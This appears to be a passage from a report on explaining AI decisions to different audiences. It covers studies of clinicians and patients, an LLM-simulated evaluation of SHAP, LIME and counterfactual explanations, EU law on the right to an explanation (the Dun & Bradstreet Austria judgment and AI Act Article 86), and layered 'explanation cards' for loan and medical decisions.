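Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians mainly wanted to know how to use an AI system's output in their existing work, while the experts cared more about technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians' needs also varied with their role and clinical setting, so "clinician" may be too broad a category to design for. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these differences are.

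*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a November news report, describes a study that gave a clinical scenario to physicians and to people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual explanations. That makes sense if patients, like Ana, care about what could have turned out differently. But satisfaction is weak evidence of understanding, and someone imagining a diagnosis may want different things from someone who has just received one.

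*XAI-Arena* (Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison, used a language model instead of real audiences for its main results. GPT-5.4 rated explanations on a scale from 1 to 7 while playing one of four roles: a machine-learning developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user with no technical background. The explanations came from SHAP, LIME, a counterfactual method called DiCE, and two global methods, one that plots how predictions change with a feature and one that measures how much each feature contributes to the model's predictive accuracy.

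The table gives standard estimates of how much of the variation in the text-only ratings was associated with the role and how much with the explanation method.

| Quality rated | Variation linked to the role | Variation linked to the method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simplicity | 71% | 19% |
| Understandability overall | 63% | 14% |
| Clarity | 60% | 11% |
| Usefulness for action | 47% | 32% |
| Faithfulness | 7% | 87% |
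| Transparency | 4% | 81% |

We would hope for this pattern if comprehensibility depends on the reader and accuracy depends on how the explanation relates to the model. The simulated end user generally gave the lowest ratings, and the two technical roles tended to give higher ones. The counterfactual method scored best on usefulness for action.

However, the roles were only short instructions. For the end-user role, GPT-5.4 was told that it had no technical background and wanted "a clear, simple explanation", so it is unsurprising that ratings of simplicity depended so much on the role. The ratings reflect a language model's simulation of these audiences, which may be closer to a stereotype than to the actual people.

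The faithfulness ratings are even harder to trust. GPT-5.4 rated each explanation using a description of the case, but it couldn't test the model being explained. It had access to the name of the method that produced the explanation, so its ratings may reflect the method's reputation. For SHAP and LIME, Fleischhauer and colleagues compared the ratings with two kinds of automatic test. The ratings correlated strongly with how stable the explanations were (0.75 on one measure), but hardly at all with how the output changed when the supposedly important features were removed (−0.13). They point out that even the correlation with stability may partly reflect SHAP scoring higher than LIME on both stability and the ratings.

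Fleischhauer and colleagues also recruited 48 people, whose ratings correlated with the language model's at 0.69. The agreement is fairly strong, but all the explanations those people rated concerned a single case about a phone company's customers. The language model could help designers cheaply discard weak explanations before testing the rest on people, though the researchers don't offer it as a direct substitute for human judges.

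### What EU law asks for

The law also distinguishes between audiences. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the case of the refused phone contract, the Court of Justice of the European Union weighed brevity against accuracy in some detail.

Dun & Bradstreet had told the customer that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing, although the phone company had turned her down for lack of creditworthiness. The Viennese court hearing the case saw clear signs that the information was false. It appointed an expert, who thought Dun & Bradstreet should disclose at least the data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores produced by the same rule over the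 surrounding 12 months, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people in her position a genuine right to an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that some scholars had disagreed, reading the GDPR as granting only a limited right to be informed. The Court reasoned that the explanation is meant to help people use their right to contest a fully automated decision that significantly affects them, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for it.

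To satisfy this right, the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in plain language, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a bare algorithm nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company must give an explanation even if the system is complex. The Court added that, for credit profiling, the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed with different data.

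In this report's terms, the Court was strict about soundness and comprehensibility and more lenient about coverage. The words "actually applied" would rule out the lender's brochure, since the model doesn't apply the rule in it. A counterfactual looks acceptable, but a letter to Ana that mentioned only her debt would be risky. The model also used her income, job and default record, and she is supposed to be able to tell which of her data it used. A safer letter would list all four features and give both changes that would have reversed the decision.

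Companies can't avoid the duty just by calling their method a trade secret. If they believe an explanation would reveal one, they must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that denied access in such cases by default. So an official may read the formula while Ana gets only a paragraph of explanation, and she has to rely on the official to check that the explanation matches the formula.

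Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can ask whoever used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The system must be a type listed in Annex III of the Act, which includes credit scoring, and the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 covers decisions people make based on an AI system's output, whereas the GDPR right in the judgment concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. But Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this may limit its practical effect.

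According to the text of the Act, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, amendments that the EU published on 24 July 2026 postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main rules on high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the amendments did not postpone it.

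However, the right may have little effect yet. It depends on a system being "high-risk", and the EU has postponed the rules for classifying systems that way, among others. The amending regulation also contains a transitional rule for systems already on the market before Chapter III applies. The Act covers the users of those systems only if the design changes significantly after that date, apart from its outright prohibitions and special rules for public authorities. Read literally, this means a private lender that keeps its current model may never owe Ana an explanation under Article 86. If the decision was fully automated, she would still have her right under the GDPR.

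Article 13 of the AI Act requires transparency towards the organisations that use a high-risk system, not the people it assesses. A loan officer should therefore get information about the system's capabilities and limitations that Ana would not. This duty is among those postponed to December 2027.

### When is a simplification acceptable?

Gilpin and colleagues think it is unethical to win people's trust with a simplified description of a complex system if those people can't understand the description's limitations. They think it is even worse to design the description to hide the system's undesirable features. A simplification is therefore acceptable in their view if its readers know where it stops being reliable.

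Many people would draw the line elsewhere. They would accept an explanation with poor coverage, which leaves things out, but not an unsound one, which says something false, as the brochure rule does. The Court's judgment fits this view fairly well, since it lets a company omit most of its algorithm but not describe a procedure it didn't use.

The distinction is useful because it is easy to apply, but it allows too much. Every fact on the bar-exam display was true, and people who saw the most facts supported a discriminatory model more often. Omissions mislead because readers assume that an explanation includes whatever matters. If the lender tells Ana only about her debt, she will probably conclude that her default made no difference. Adding one sentence, "There is also another way to qualify," would prevent this. It would also meet Gilpin and colleagues' condition, because she would know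 that the explanation was partial.

Some philosophers of science defend the use of false statements in explanations. To explain why halving a gas's volume doubles its pressure, physicists assume that its molecules never collide with each other, although they collide constantly. Michael Strevens argues that this idealisation helps because it shows that the collisions make no difference to the result. Catherine Elgin calls such falsehoods "felicitous" and holds that they can contribute to understanding. On this view, requiring every statement in an explanation to be true would make science harder to understand without making it more accurate about what affects the result.

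Some simplifications of a model meet that standard. If the lender's program rejects one particular 1,000-digit reference number, the ordinary loan rule is strictly false, but leaving out the exception does Ana no harm because it has no bearing on her application or on anything she might do about it. The brochure rule fails the standard because it rules out the job route, which is one of the two ways Ana could have got a loan.

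Whether a falsehood matters therefore depends on the reader's question. To someone testing the program for bugs, the special reference number could be the most important fact about it. Scientists also know more about the simplifications they use than loan applicants do. A physicist who uses the gas model knows that molecules collide and can look up when the assumption breaks down. The defence of idealisation works best for readers who already satisfy Gilpin and colleagues' condition, so it does little to justify a lender telling convenient falsehoods to people who cannot recognise them.

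Whoever writes an explanation has to know what the reader will use it for to know that an omission or a falsehood is harmless. A lender that can't tell whether Ana will pay off her debt, dispute her record or complain to a regulator should be more cautious about leaving things out.

### Explanations in layers

One compromise is to give everyone a short explanation and let those who need more detail read further. Ana could get a sentence, her adviser a page, the auditor the table of 16 cases, and the regulator the program itself. Each would get a different balance of comprehensibility and accuracy.

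Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose something close to the second layer in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, and tells her to raise her balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year, assuming that a larger balance would also be enough and that the advice will still hold when she is 34 and earns a little more. The bank's advice can be a correct counterfactual even if either assumption is false.

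An explanation card adds the missing conditions in plain language. Günther and colleagues made one for a decision tree trained on German credit data, with amounts in Deutschmarks (DM). The card's advice to an applicant with no savings is to open a savings account and put 100 DM in it. The advice also holds for larger savings, and the applicant's housing and other loans don't affect it. But it holds only as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account, a condition few people would guess. A new job or another dependant might also change the decision.

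Their card for a doctor, by contrast, concerns a model that predicts heart disease. For each feature, it plots the SHAP values of similar patients. For a 43-year-old, such a plot might suggest that the predicted risk rises with age. In one of their examples, the plot rises while the patient's predicted risk falls, because a change in age also alters the SHAP values of other features. The card therefore adds a band showing how much the prediction changes when age changes. If the band is wide, the doctor knows not to use the plot to judge the effect of age.

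For the loan model, Ana's card could be very short: "The model denied you because of your high debt and past default. You would get the loan if your debt were low and your income stayed high, even with the default and a less stable job. You would also get it if you had a clean record and your job stayed stable, whatever your income and debt." This card contains both routes to approval, so a careful reader could recover the whole rule. With a larger model, the card would cover only a region around the applicant.

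The cards help mainly by moving work from the reader to the provider, who has access to the model and can find out where the advice fails. They also meet Gilpin and colleagues' condition by stating the limits of the simplification. Günther and colleagues accept that a card will sometimes show that an explanation supports no useful conclusion. It is better for a doctor to learn this from the card than by relying on the explanation when treating a patient.

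The argument for the cards relies on theorems and legal analysis, so it doesn't show how well people understand the cards. Günther and colleagues do cite VanNostrand and colleagues, who found that people more easily understand counterfactuals that describe a range of acceptable values. But a card is several times as long as the advice alone, and some of its conditions will be irrelevant to any given reader. Hiding the conditions until someone asks for them may not help much, since progressive disclosure did little to reduce mental load in Anik and Bunt's experiment.

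Layers also make it tempting to be careless at the top. A lender might print the brochure rule on the first page, put the job route in an appendix, and claim that the explanation as a whole was accurate, but anyone who stopped after the first page would be misled. A reasonable test is that a deeper layer may add to the layers above it but should never have to retract anything in them. The brochure rule fails this test because the appendix has to correct it, while "Your high debt and past default led to the denial" passes because the full rule only fills in the reasons.

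The lower layers protect Ana only if somebody reads them and can act on them. The clinicians in Mingels and Penders' study reported limited legal and organisational support for responding to errors or uncertainty in AI systems. A doctor who learns from a card that a plot is unreliable needs permission to disregard the plot and time to do something else. In lending, auditors, regulators and courts would have to compare the short explanation with the program. The Austrian customer won an enforceable order for an explanation in 2019 and was still in court over it in 2025.
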